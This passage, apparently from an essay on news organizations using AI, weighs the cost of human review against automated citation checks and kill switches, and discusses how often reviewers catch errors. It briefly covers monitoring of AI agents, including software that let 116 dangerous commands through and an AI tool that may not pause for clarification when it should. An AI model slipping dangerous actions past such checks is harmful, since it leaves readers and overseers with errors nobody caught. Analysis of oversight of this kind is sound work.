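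Source records could also keep human review worthwhile for longer as error rates fall. If they cut a check from ten minutes to two without lowering the catch rate, the break-even error rate at a loss of 500 would fall from 2.3% to about 0.45%. But a label can be wrong, and a reviewer may assume that a sentence with a source is safe. The records also don't help with omissions, since there is no sentence to label.

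Automated citation checks cost so little that they can remain worthwhile long after error rates have fallen too low to justify human review. Suppose a check costs the equivalent of six seconds of staff time per output and catches half of all errors. If each uncaught error costs 500, the check saves money as long as the error rate is above about 0.04%. If it also wrongly flags one output in 100 and each false alarm takes ten minutes to resolve, the threshold doubles to about 0.08%, still far below the 2.3% threshold for human review.

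Reuters insists on being able to switch off a tool, but an organization relies on its other safeguards to know when to do so. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day, a new fault affects 1% of them, and an evaluation finds the fault two weeks later, 140 wrong answers will already have gone out. Switching off the chatbot won't correct those answers, and it will be a difficult decision if the organization no longer has enough staff to do the work by hand.

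Newsrooms already manage people without checking every decision. Fletcher told the Reuters Institute that thousands of BBC staff make editorial decisions mostly on their own every day, with fairly significant risks, and can ask a central team for help. He wants to govern AI in a similar way.

That approach works only if someone recognizes when to ask. AI tools have begun to do some of this. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. A newsroom has more reason to trust a BBC journalist's judgment about when to ask than an AI tool's, because she has training and a career at stake.

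### Keeping full review anyway

The best reason to keep full review is that a careful reader can notice a problem nobody thought to test for. A citation checker checks only citations, and a pattern review measures only what someone chose to count. Someone who reads a random sample can notice any kind of problem, but only in the outputs she reads, so she would probably miss a single false accusation among thousands of sound articles.

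Full review is easiest to defend where an error would ruin someone who never agreed to the risk. If an error causes a loss of 50,000, few law firms or small newspapers will ever see enough error-free outputs to justify ending full review. Lawyers in Florida must vouch for their citations however accurate their tools become.

Defenders of full review can add that catch rates can be raised. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, rewards and immediate feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. Before deciding that people can't do the job, an organization that has let its reviewers become careless could shorten their shifts, plant test errors and tell them what they missed.

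A person who approves a thousand sound texts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be sound. If reviewers catch only 5% of errors, as the testers did late in their sessions, a ten-minute check to prevent a loss of 50,000 is worthwhile only while the error rate is above 0.4%. Adding human review to a good automated check may also achieve little. Anthropic's software let through 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' misses were unrelated to the software's, their review would have stopped about 16 of those 116, but they would have had to answer every request in every session.

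Approval without a real review can do harm. If a publisher uses it to claim the EU exemption from labeling an AI-written article, readers get neither a warning nor a real check, and the editor who approved the article may be blamed for an error she had little chance of finding.

The choice therefore depends heavily on the catch rate, and few organizations measure it. After the *Wisconsin State Journal* published its story about an invented business, Matthew DeFour, a bureau chief at the nonprofit newsroom Wisconsin Watch, told CJR that his own newsroom would have caught that kind of error. He may be right, but his newsroom can only be sure if it puts a few invented businesses into drafts and counts how many the editors find.
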